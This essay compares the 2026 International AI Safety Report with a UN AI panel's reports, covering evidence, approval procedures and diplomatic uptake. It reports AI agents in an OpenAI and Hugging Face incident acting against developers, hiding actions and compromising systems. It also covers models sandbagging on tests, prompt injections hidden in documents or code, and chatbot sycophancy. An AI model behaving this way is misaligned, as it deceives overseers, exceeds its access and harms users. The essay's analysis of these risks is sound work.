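| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN AI panel's *Preliminary Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | A team of more than 30 under Bengio | The panel's 40 members, with help from UN drafting staff |
| Time | About a year, from the start of planning in February 2025 | About three months from the first meeting, with some six weeks of writing |
| Latest evidence | Before December 2025 | Figures up to May 2026 |
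| Treatment of uncertainty | Forecasts, four scenarios and a list of evidence gaps in each section | Cautious wording, conflicting studies side by side and one list of evidence gaps |

### What happens to a number

The panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors. They collected public information on clusters up to early 2025 and estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power.

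Descriptions of countries' shares of known AI computing capacity tend to leave out the word "known". One passage of the United Nations report includes it, but a note under a chart omits it and refers to the United States as hosting close to 75% of global capacity. At the launch, a reporter asked about the two countries' "roughly 90% of global AI computing power", and neither co-chair corrected the figure.

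The shares may also have changed. Five large American companies raised their capital spending from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, so much of today's hardware is newer than the list. The United States is clearly far ahead, but a negotiator who wanted to divide costs or access in proportion to computing power would need a newer count.

The panel also reports that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and in particular from a study by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, who timed human experts on a set of tasks, gave the tasks to AI agents, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeded half the time. A chart in the panel's report shows a doubling every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months since October 2024. An agent that manages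 one-hour tasks today would manage 12-hour tasks in two years at the slower rate and 37-hour tasks at the faster one.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while the scale on the panel's chart runs to four hours. Both figures can be right, because tasks must be much shorter for agents to meet a stricter standard of success. An agent that fails half the time is not much use unsupervised, so delegates comparing such figures need to know which success rate each one assumes.

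The capability levels in both reports are now out of date. In July the panel expected that AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By December 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The rates of increase are less out of date. The same chart shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests of AI into one scale, rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimated that it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

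Some numbers changed between the panel's chapters and its executive summary. According to the chapter on the economy, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the summary, the figure is "over 60%" of jobs, the starting year is 1945 and the United States is not mentioned. Another passage reports that automated laboratories collected data on materials more than ten times as fast as before. The summary describes this as a tenfold increase in the speed of discovering materials, which is a much bigger claim. Slips like these are to be expected after six weeks of writing, but they matter because governments that work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish have only the summary in their own language.

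### Acting before the evidence is complete

At the launch, Ressa said that "policy fails when it waits for evidence" and that it also fails when it acts without any. A small calculation shows what this evidence dilemma depends on.

Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system will cause damage worth 200. A precaution that would prevent the damage costs 10, and a study now under way will settle whether the danger is real. If the government acts now, it pays 10. If it waits and there is no danger, it pays nothing. If it waits and the danger is real, either the study comes first and the government pays 10 for the precaution, or the damage comes first and it loses 200. Call the chance that the damage comes first d. The expected cost of waiting is then

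0.1 × [200d + 10(1 − d)] = 1 + 19d.

If the danger has a 10% chance of being real, waiting has a lower expected loss than acting as long as d, the chance that the harm arrives before proof does, is below about 47%. If early signs raise the chance that the danger is real to 30%, the expected loss from waiting becomes 3 + 57d, and waiting is better only if d is below about 12%. A cautious government can therefore reasonably wait for proof if a harm would develop slowly, but act on suspicion if it would develop fast. Faster research makes waiting safer because it lowers d.

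The example leaves out the risk that a rule adopted early will turn out to be useless and hard to repeal, especially once companies have built their compliance departments around it.

A yearly report shortens the wait for evidence but cannot remove it. The panel's figures ran to May 2026, and its next annual report is due in May 2027. If the length of tasks that AI can manage keeps doubling every four to seven months, those tasks will be three to eight times as long by then. The same problem arose after the older report's first edition. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, announced the first of that report's "Key Updates", which publish new evidence between full editions.

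The UN AI panel uses thematic briefs to respond to new developments. In July, its members named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects. Their first brief covered none of these because an incident that summer seemed more urgent. The panel would have been slower to change subjects if it had needed governments to approve an annual work plan.

States could also agree in advance what evidence will trigger which action. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, mentions such "if-then" commitments in his foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. For example, states might agree that if a model passes a certain test of dangerous capability, its developer must add certain safeguards before releasing it. They would argue about the test before anyone knew whose model would pass it first, so they should argue more honestly. They would also have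 agreed on what a result meant before it arrived.

AI companies already act on partial evidence. Twelve of them published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. Several also released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Companies' danger thresholds are weak because each company sets its own and decides whether its model has reached it. The panel found no standardised evaluation or outside verification of these thresholds. Models that recognise a test can also deliberately do badly on it. An agreement between states would therefore have to specify what level counts as dangerous, who runs the test, and what happens if the result is ambiguous.

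### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, shows how experts can assess a recent event without waiting for a large literature. It draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research on AI agents. The brief is dated 21 September 2026, about two months after the incident ended in July.

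They consider it established that AI agents acted against their developers' intentions, tried to hide some of their actions and compromised parts of both companies' systems, without a person directing the individual steps. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI press release, Bengio says that three conditions for losing control had come together outside the laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people want (a misaligned goal), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel also finds that the people responsible had overlooked basic cybersecurity.

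The experts consider it possible that the same mechanisms will lead to something much worse when agents are more capable, but they give no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They add that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

This division is sensible because a single case can prove that something happens but not how often. To estimate a rate, the experts would also need to know how many similar tests ended without trouble, and OpenAI has those records. The press release goes further than the evidence when it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", since one failure with basic precautions missing is weak evidence for that claim.

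The experts' message changed during 2026 partly because the definition of loss of control changed. In February, Bengio and colleagues defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The summer's incident would not count under that definition, since people did stop it. The September brief defines the term more broadly, as a situation in which people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A delegate who quotes the two texts side by side could easily overstate how much the evidence changed.

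In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel drew the wrong lesson from an incident involving AI agents. In their view, a company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and did not enforce its rules, so the harmful route was the logical one. They would hold the company liable rather than look for a technical fix, and they question why the panel chose this incident for its first brief.

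Critics are right about some of the panel's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. But it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group, which attributes a motive that records of an agent's output cannot establish.

Their larger argument is less convincing, because a company's negligence and a misaligned agent can both be part of the same event. An air crash investigator who finds a cracked wing and a skipped inspection will report both. The panel also reports both problems, calling neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson and tracing the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices".

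The brief discusses liability but notes the difficulty of proving what caused the harm, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues reply that misbehaviour by companies already justifies action, without any appeal to disputed catastrophes. That is true of harms a court can price and a company can pay for, but their argument doesn't help much with a loss that would bankrupt the company responsible.

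### Does the definition hide the people who build AI?

A related dispute began in July over a paragraph near the start of the UN AI panel's preliminary report. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the report's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. In 2023 it dropped both phrases and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored "designed to operate". The UN panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives. It describes AI systems as able to "perceive, learn and act", and says modern ones "learn from experience represented by data".

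Salvaggio objects that this definition makes autonomy look like a natural property of machines, when engineers and managers decide how much of it to allow. He also dislikes the word "experience" for data that people have selected. Governments borrow definitions from one another, so he expects their laws to leave out these human choices too.

Salvaggio has the wording right. The panel's next sentence does mention people, but only as the source of the texts, images and code from which AI learns. Elsewhere, though, the report says directly that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards, access and release, and that 91% of the notable models of 2025 came from the private sector. It calls AI's persuasive effect "engineered, not inevitable", and says that a developer's choices after the initial training can raise a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%. Salvaggio himself quotes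 a passage that names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, though he thinks the rest undermines it.

The legal danger is also smaller than he suggests. A law needs a definition of AI to establish which products it covers, and a separate definition to establish who has duties. The EU's AI Act places its duties on "providers" and "deployers", and defines those terms separately from AI. A country that copied the panel's paragraph into a statute could still define separately who has duties.

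Loose wording can still do harm when the panel discusses particular problems. The panel writes that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations. Chatbots flatter largely because companies trained them on people's approval and then released them. A minister who reads the panel's sentence may think first of warning users, and only later of asking companies what behaviour they reward. The panel could fix both the sentence and the definition in its 2027 report by saying who builds these systems and who sets their objectives.

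### Evidence that is missing

Companies hold much of the evidence that governments want. Outsiders can question a commercial model, but they usually cannot examine its internal workings, as some methods for detecting dishonesty require. They also see little of what happens after release. The panel notes that companies have no common standard for analysing how people use their products while protecting privacy. For models that anyone can download, even the developer may not know who uses them or for what.

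Published tests fill this gap only partly. A model may have memorised the answers during training, so testers increasingly keep their questions private. A test of the model alone can also miss failures that arise from the tools, surroundings and users of a finished product. The panel cites attacks that hid instructions in the documents or code an AI programming tool was reading. With some popular tools, as many as 84% of these attacks made the tool carry out a harmful command.

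Studies of AI in actual use are fewer and slower. Bengio told reporters that research on employment takes a year or two, and the technology changes in that time. Governments know even less about how well their own remedies work. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from codes of ethics to binding laws, and found that few include a way to measure their effectiveness.

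Evidence from poorer countries is also thin because most researchers and most of the data are elsewhere. Economic studies concentrate on the United States, Europe and formal employment, and the panel warns that policy based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Testing only in English also misses errors that occur in other languages. For Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides.

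Good results do not always transfer to other settings. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, but it worked alongside an existing network that made sure patients got treatment. A health ministry without such a network would learn little from the software's accuracy.

Researchers have tried to coordinate what they study next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting in May 2026, updates an earlier list of research problems to reflect more capable agents and more misuse. A shared list may help funders avoid duplication, but it does not give anyone access to a company's data.

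### States that run their own tests

Governments can also produce evidence themselves. Several have set up public institutes that test AI models, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union founded a network of these institutes. Its members have run joint tests in which they agreed on a kind of harm to look for, wrote and translated questions, put them to the same model under the same settings, and compared the results. If two institutes get different results from the same model, their methods differ, and it is much better to discover this before negotiations begin.

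In an exercise that Singapore led and published in 2025, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards worked somewhat less well in languages other than English. The institutes also used AI to mark the answers, but concluded that people still had to check the marking.

Joint tests could help multilateral talks in two ways. States can use them to supply the research that their own resolution bars the UN AI panel from doing. A delegate will also find it harder to dismiss a result that her own country's institute helped to produce.

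The method has limits. Institutes can test downloadable models freely, but they depend on companies for access to other models. China was not among the network's founders, and most countries have no institute at all. The United Nations report lists the network among several forums it describes as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

A country with a small budget can still contribute native speakers, whom the richer institutes lack, to write test questions and judge the answers. Hiring them costs far less than a computing cluster, and a test in Tigrinya has little value without them.

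## Who reviews and approves the findings

After experts draft an assessment, someone has to approve the final text. Governments that approve a text will find it harder to disown later, but they can also weaken or delay it. Experts who publish on their own authority can be quick and blunt, but no government has to accept what they write.

At the IPCC, governments approve the summary of each report sentence by sentence. For the International AI Safety Report, governments nominate advisers who can comment but not make decisions. The UN AI panel publishes without seeking any government's approval. Morse and her colleagues at Oxford wanted a council of states to vote on the panel's annual report.

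### Line-by-line approval

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how the IPCC's authors first reach agreement among themselves through repeated meetings and debate, without voting. If they still disagree, they express the uncertainty in the IPCC's defined terms or set out the rival interpretations. Outside reviewers comment on the drafts in several rounds.

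The authors also write a much shorter summary for policymakers, which governments approve. Delegates and authors go through the draft sentence by sentence in a plenary session, moving on once no government objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole without editing. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, follows much the same procedure.

No government has a formal veto at the IPCC. Under its governing principles, a government that cannot agree may have its view recorded. But a summary with recorded objections loses much of the value of unanimous approval, so chairs try hard to satisfy every government.

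Unanimous agreement is difficult with 195 governments. If each independently had a 1% chance of refusing a contested sentence, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99 to the power of 195, or about 14%. This figure is only an illustration, because real governments coordinate and trade concessions. Still, an author who expects this kind of approval session has good reason to draft cautiously.

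In a 2016 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the versions governments approved and found that approval mainly made the text longer. This fits delegates' incentives, because a delegate who dislikes a sentence can more easily get a qualification or an example added than get the sentence removed. Kari De Pryck, who studied the summary of the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report, treats the agreed wording as the result of bargaining between governments and authors.

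However, governments sometimes delete material from a summary. In Berlin in 2014, they took figures that grouped countries' emissions by income out of the summary on limiting climate change, although the figures stayed in the full report. A government could want the figures removed even if it thought they were correct, because they could have affected who would be asked to pay. The American and Chinese shares of the world's computing power would be an obvious candidate for deletion from an AI summary.

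Governments can also disagree about when a report should appear. Since 2024, IPCC members have argued over whether the next working-group reports should be ready for the second global stocktake, in 2028. The European Union and many small island states wanted them by then. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, objected that a faster schedule would leave developing countries too little time to contribute research and review drafts. Governments left meetings in Sofia in August 2024 and Hangzhou in February 2025 without a timetable. The objection is reasonable, but a government that would rather negotiate without the report also has a reason to raise it. Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026 that climate politics had made IPCC approval increasingly difficult.

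### A two-thirds vote with footnotes

In April 2025, Morse and colleagues proposed a procedure designed to avoid this kind of deadlock. Each of four working groups would write a report on its subject and update it six months later. A group could publish its report as a preliminary draft once two-thirds of its members approved. The Expert Committee would combine the groups' work into one annual report, agree on it by consensus, and include every credible position on a disputed question.

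The report would then go to the council of 40 elected states. A government would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording. The council would approve the whole report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Any member that disagreed could say so in a footnote. Morse and her colleagues compare these footnotes to treaty reservations, by which a state joins a treaty but exempts itself from particular provisions.

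A two-thirds majority of the 40 members is 27 votes, so 14 states could block either an amendment or approval of the report. A council like this is much harder to block than a plenary that works by consensus. Even if each member had an independent 20% chance of voting against the report, it would fail only about 2% of the time.

The rule protects the experts from a few hostile governments but not from a large bloc. The G77 has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If the council had the same proportions, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than the 27 needed to rewrite a sentence. The G77 would probably not vote together on every sentence, since it includes governments as different as India and Saudi Arabia. But the northern states that resisted any government influence over the panel had a further reason to dislike this form of it, because they could be outvoted.

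The footnotes are the best part of the plan because an objecting government would have to put its name to a specific objection, and negotiators would learn who disagreed with what. Early publication by the working groups would also help, because governments that amended the annual report could not hide the original finding. However, a government could use its footnote as an excuse whenever somebody cited the finding against it. Companies would have a similar right to add footnotes through an industry council, but only if all its members agreed on the footnote, which competitors rarely would.

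### Advisers who comment

Governments have a weaker role in the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition's Expert Advisory Panel had 32 seats, with one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency.

An adviser like Zhu can warn the writers that a passage is wrong or that his government will misread it, but he can't insist on a change, and the writers don't need his approval. Governments can therefore see the text early without being able to delay it. The writers also need this check because they may cite work that has not been peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, the writers judge such sources by their originality, impact, and how openly the researchers describe their methods and limitations.

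A government that nominates an adviser has agreed to be consulted, but it has not approved the findings. Even Bommasani writes at one point that the 2025 edition had "the endorsement of 30 nations", though in his fuller account the countries only nominated advisers. If a delegate presents nomination as approval, a government that dislikes the findings will correct the claim.

Bommasani thinks the report should only bring evidence together, and that researchers need a separate process for finding out what they agree on. He proposes that NeurIPS, a research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, run pilots of this process. He made the proposal before the UN AI panel existed, but it would still be useful, because the signatures of 40 experts reveal little about what thousands of other researchers think. However, researchers from rich countries and large companies are prominent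 at such conferences, so a vote there is unlikely to reassure a government that doubts the fairness of a panel of 40.

### How the UN AI panel clears a text

The founding resolution left the UN AI panel to set its own decision rules. Bengio and Ressa explained the rules to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the preliminary report came out. The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is an automatic transcript of that briefing.

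The members chose seven themes together, ranked the working groups they wanted to join, and gave everyone access to every group's drafts and meetings. In each group a volunteer kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. The whole panel met weekly. After meeting in Madrid in April, the members added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Any member could attend its meetings.

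Ressa said that any member could challenge wording, add evidence, or say they could not support a particular wording. At the end, each member had time to read the whole report and say yes or no. A member who said no could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but could not stop publication. According to Bengio, nobody used this option.

If ten of the 40 members think a finding is wrong, the other 30 can apparently still publish it. The minimum majority is less clear. Bengio spoke of including points on which there was "a sufficient majority", which could mean 21 members or 35. Tucker and colleagues later asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its treatment of minority views.

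The absence of recorded dissent is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because someone who rejects one sentence about wages but supports the rest of the report has little reason to vote against all of it. The July report shows no dissent, although Ressa told the Assembly that dissent "stays visible". Its disclaimer refers to the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where the United Nations editors presumably meant "unanimous". A mistake in the sentence describing how far the experts agreed suggests that a slower final reading would have been worthwhile.

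The members could easily improve on this by voting on each main finding separately and printing the result beside it. A delegate would learn far more from "37 of 40 members support this finding" than from "broad consensus". Members from countries that punish inconvenient opinions could vote without having their names published.

The procedure also favours members who have more time. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and those in the editorial group had the most influence over late changes. Members whose employers free them for this work may have more power over the wording, although no formal rule gives it to them.

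No government or UN official has to approve the panel's findings, which the United Nations states "are not subject to UN review or approval". The staff who helped draft the report answered to the panel on its substance and to the UN's university only on administrative matters. Governments have more influence over which subjects the panel covers than over what it writes about them. In their July report, the panel's members offered to take on new tasks set by member states, which would partly provide the guidance that the G77 had sought in the negotiations.

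Outside review is the weakest part of the procedure. Bengio did not mention any outside review of the preliminary report, and said the panel might later set up a way to consult other experts. The panel's forty specialists can check each other's work, but only a few will know the literature on any one subject well. An outside economist given three days with the chapter on the economy might have caught the summary's garbled figure about new jobs.

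At the June meeting, the British representative asked whether the UN panel would publish its method and how members and non-members had divided the drafting. Ressa replied that drafting was collective, but neither co-chair answered the question about publication. The EU's AI Act panel has a clearer duty under *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), which requires its members to adopt rules by simple majority, including rules on voting, and review them at least every two years. Members need the secretariat's agreement to do so, a requirement the UN panel would be wise not to copy.

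Written rules matter most for thematic briefs, which receive less scrutiny than the annual reports. Neither co-chair told the Assembly whether a brief needs the same sign-off from all 40 members. A brief about a recent incident can reasonably go through a lighter procedure, since one travelling member should not be able to delay it for a month. But the panel should decide in advance how many members must read a brief and who outside the panel must check it. If it decides case by case, critics will suspect that it gave the least scrutiny to the conclusions it liked best.

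Tucker and colleagues go further, proposing that the panel publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. This conflicts with the confidentiality that Ressa described as a safeguard against interference. She has a point, because members will be less willing to change their minds if their governments and employers can read the minutes. Publishing outside reviewers' comments and the panel's replies would reveal most of the reasoning without putting the same pressure on members.

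### Commitment and speed

The table compares the procedures. The times are for a whole cycle of work, including research, writing and review.

| Procedure | Who can change a sentence | Who can block the text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments by consensus, with authors checking the wording against the full report | In practice, any government that holds out | Six to seven years |
| Biodiversity panel | The same | The same | About three years |
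| Oxford proposal | The experts, or 27 of 40 elected states | 14 of the 40 states | One year |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers | No government or adviser | About a year |
| UN AI panel | Its members, with a small group for urgent edits | No single member | One year, but about three months for the preliminary report |

Government approval accounts for only part of the difference in speed. An IPCC approval session lasts days or weeks, while the authors spend years reading a huge literature and answering reviewers. A short AI report could go through a government vote within a year, as Morse and her colleagues planned. The greater danger is that governments would also negotiate the outline and schedule, as they do at the IPCC, because each negotiation gives someone a chance to delay.

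Findings about AI can go out of date quickly. If progress continues at the rate the UN AI panel reports, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double five to nine times during a three-year cycle. A statement about capabilities could already have been wrong for two years when governments meet for a week to agree on its wording.

The June meeting also suggested what line-by-line approval of an AI report would be like. The G77 asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped that the recommendations would be practical. India wanted the experts to keep strictly to the mandate and not prescribe policy. Russia expected a politically neutral text that covered only non-military uses, while France urged the experts not to be afraid to sound the alarm. The co-chairs did not have to act on these requests. Under the IPCC's procedure,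 they would have had to satisfy all of these governments before publishing a summary.

Approval causes such delays, but it is supposed to commit governments to the findings. It does so to some extent, since a delegate can hardly call a sentence bad science after their own government has accepted it, but the commitment is limited. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. The United States also left the IPCC after decades of approving its summaries.

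Approval therefore seems to do more to keep governments from disputing the facts than to get them to act on them. This helps when a negotiation depends on a disputed fact, but much less when the dispute is over who should pay, which is also when governments have the strongest motive to bargain over the wording.

A drawback of the UN AI panel's independence is that governments never committed to its findings, so a minister can ignore them without breaking a promise. The experts can make ignoring them more embarrassing by being right and by correcting their errors openly, but this takes several years of reports, and the panel may not have that much time.

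### Choosing a procedure

As a rule of thumb, a text should need government approval only if governments are about to base a commitment on it and its content will stay true for much longer than the approval takes. Otherwise, the experts should publish it on their own authority.

In an "if-then" commitment on safeguards, for example, governments should approve the description of the test, the passing mark and the definition of a safeguard, because these should stay the same for some time and will apply to every state. Approval should preferably be by a two-thirds vote with named objections rather than by consensus. Governments should let experts decide whether a particular model has passed the test, because the developer's home state would have a strong reason to block an unfavourable finding.

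Experts should be able to publish a warning about a new incident without waiting for governments. Governments can have advisers read the draft for a few days, as they do for the International AI Safety Report, provided the experts can publish if the advisers are late. Experts who want this freedom should write down their voting threshold and rules for outside review before the first serious dispute, because any rule written afterwards will look like an attempt to favour one side.

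## Bringing the findings into negotiations

The UN AI panel could publish its July report without government consent, but only governments could turn the findings into rules or funding. The panel gave them the report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By the end of November, diplomats had produced a summary of that meeting, held a second summit and called for a global risk framework, so it is possible to check which findings they took up.

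### The Geneva Dialogue

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, led the preparations. They received over 1,500 written submissions, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, as Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. From January, the consultations covered four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, gaps in access and capacity, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. The panel had no members until February, so its findings could not have influenced the choice of themes.

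Attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the opening session that more than 4,000 people had registered, so the higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend. The summary's figures are safer to use.

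The United Nations programme gave the panel one hour on the first morning, and one member from each of its seven working groups spoke. Ministers spoke immediately afterwards, and the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* shows how little time they had to discuss science. Most countries had three minutes, while blocs and heads of state or government had five, after which their microphones were cut off. The speaker for the Group of 77 and China was cut off just as she reached the panel's future role. That afternoon, the sessions on opportunities and on capacity gaps ran at the same time, so one-person delegations had to choose between them.

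Governments and blocs made 29 statements that morning. Five of them, from the G77, Lesotho, Luxembourg, Algeria and Spain, referred to the panel's report or its findings. Kenya thanked the Secretary-General for convening the panel but did not mention its findings. China and France mentioned neither the panel nor the report. Five is a modest number, but ministers had received the report only five days earlier, and many had probably brought finished speeches.

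The five speakers also differed in how warmly they received the report. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, called it useful and said it would help leaders make the right choices. Algeria's minister "took note" of it with appreciation. At the UN, taking note of a document implies neither approval nor disapproval, so a government that uses the phrase makes no commitment, even if it adds praise.

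López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
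- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must count throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place for countries to work together.

Few governments would object to any of these. None of the four mentions testing AI models or the difficulty of controlling them, topics that took up much of Yoshua Bengio's speech as the panel's co-chair.

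### What governments wanted from a report on risks

The written submissions help explain the omission. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Compare the Cloud. Because civil society sent the most submissions, adding them all up would give a misleading idea of what governments wanted, and only governments will negotiate the next text.

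A government may care about safety but still be able to do very little with a warning that an AI model may be dangerous, because its ministries have nobody who can test the model. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). For a government without such a team, capacity-building is partly a way to improve safety.

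The ranking still creates a problem for scientists who write about risk. Their strongest warnings appeal most to groups that already agree and have no vote, while governments turn to the chapters on unequal access. Governments can do this easily because the panel's broad mandate covers seven domains, which gives every delegation something it can use. A narrower report on frontier risks, like the one Bengio chairs outside the UN, gives governments fewer other topics to turn to, but those that want computing power may not read it.

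Findings that concern both safety and capacity are the most likely to make it into negotiations. On 22 November the panel published a thematic brief on capacity-building, which points out the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages to find out where the systems fail or are unsafe. A government can support this as training for its own researchers, and the rest of the world learns about faults that English-language tests miss. Some findings can't be presented this way. Training civil servants in Maseru will not produce a reliable way to control a frontier model built in California, so a government that reads the report for its capacity needs will tend to skip the findings on control.

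### How a finding can affect a negotiation

A scientific finding can affect what diplomats discuss, the terms they use, who can make a credible demand, and whether a minister thinks the subject is worth the effort. It rarely persuades diplomats to change position.

Agenda-setting is the earliest way findings can influence negotiations, and the easiest to miss. The panel came too late to shape the agenda in Geneva, but António Guterres used his opening speech to present the science as three warnings, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it and the spread of convincing falsehoods. He chose these himself, and the seven working groups' findings would have supported other lists. Whoever introduces a report to busy ministers has considerable influence over how they understand it.

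Common definitions matter more once states begin drafting. Cambodia's minister asked for cooperation on monitoring incidents, so that one country's lessons could benefit the rest. This works only if everyone counts the same things. If one state reports every successful attack on an AI system and another reports only those that cause injury, their totals can't be meaningfully compared. A panel that belongs to no government can propose a definition without giving any country's existing law an advantage, but its definitions have to be consistent. The panel's September brief on the OpenAI incident defined losing control more widely than Bengio's other report had in February, so negotiators who want to write "loss of control" into a text will have to choose one definition.

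A baseline is a minimum that every system must meet, and states likewise cannot set one sensibly without knowing what present systems do. According to the United Nations transcript, a co-chair of the next day's session on trust cited Guterres's request for common baselines for the most advanced systems alongside the evidence that Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, had presented.

The evidence also helps delegations with few experts. Lesotho's deputy prime minister agreed with the report that AI's effects would depend on governments' policy choices as well as on the technology. She then listed Lesotho's priorities and proposed a framework to help countries turn scattered public records into data that AI systems can use. The proposal came from Lesotho's situation and its 2025 AI policy, but citing the report gave her more authority and made it harder to dismiss her as merely repeating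 a donor's brief or her own ministry's opinion. The report did not give her anything to offer in return for funding, so a rich country could accept all its findings on unequal capacity and still decline to pay.

Political leaders can use a scientific report to justify decisions that others may oppose. A minister who wants stricter rules on AI must explain to colleagues, and perhaps to an angry company, why the government should act now. Citing the agreement of forty scientists from every region is more persuasive than expressing personal worry. In Geneva, Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, cited science as a reminder of how narrow governments' window of opportunity was. He also reported measures Spain already supported, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes. Evidence is probably more useful to politicians who are already inclined to act than to those who are not.

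Global Issues reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's High-Level Week in September, compared with three in 2017. The panel released its first brief that same week, but after a summer of AI incidents, leaders would have talked about AI without the brief.

### Why the panel makes no recommendations

Bengio told the delegates in Geneva that the report contained no specific policy recommendations and that making them was the delegates' role. Ressa told ministers and lawmakers that it was up to them to decide what to do with the findings. The panel's non-prescriptive mandate is one reason the report leaves out recommendations. Bengio gave another at the launch, when he argued that they would politicise the work. A report that recommended licensing AI developers would serve the supporters of licensing, and opponents would then have a motive to attack the evidence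 as well as the advice. According to Mila, the institute Bengio founded, the co-chairs see the report as a common baseline that governments everywhere can draw on.

Whether a country should accept slower growth in exchange for a lower risk of disaster depends on what its people value, and 40 computer scientists, economists and lawyers have no special authority to decide it.

Delegates can easily praise a text without recommendations and then ignore it. If the panel never says what a finding would require, each delegate can say it requires the policy they already preferred. Aneja and Gupta argue that many of the harms discussed in Geneva were well documented long before the Dialogue, but that there is no process for turning evidence into obligations. They also complain that both the panel's report and the Dialogue seldom identify the companies and governments responsible for a harm. They want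 the UN to separate questions that still need deliberation from harms with ample evidence, and to base disclosure and accountability requirements on those harms.

The panel's members also went beyond description in Geneva. Bengio called the present path "seriously dangerous" and said that member states and the public needed to wake up. The speaker for the working group on security said that the world needed rapid, coordinated international standards. Another speaker said that governance must extend to the design of the systems that decide what people see. Ressa handed over the report, saying "Please act." A government that objects to scientists giving political advice could object to all of these statements. The panel therefore took some of the political risk of making recommendations without giving governments a specific proposal to consider.

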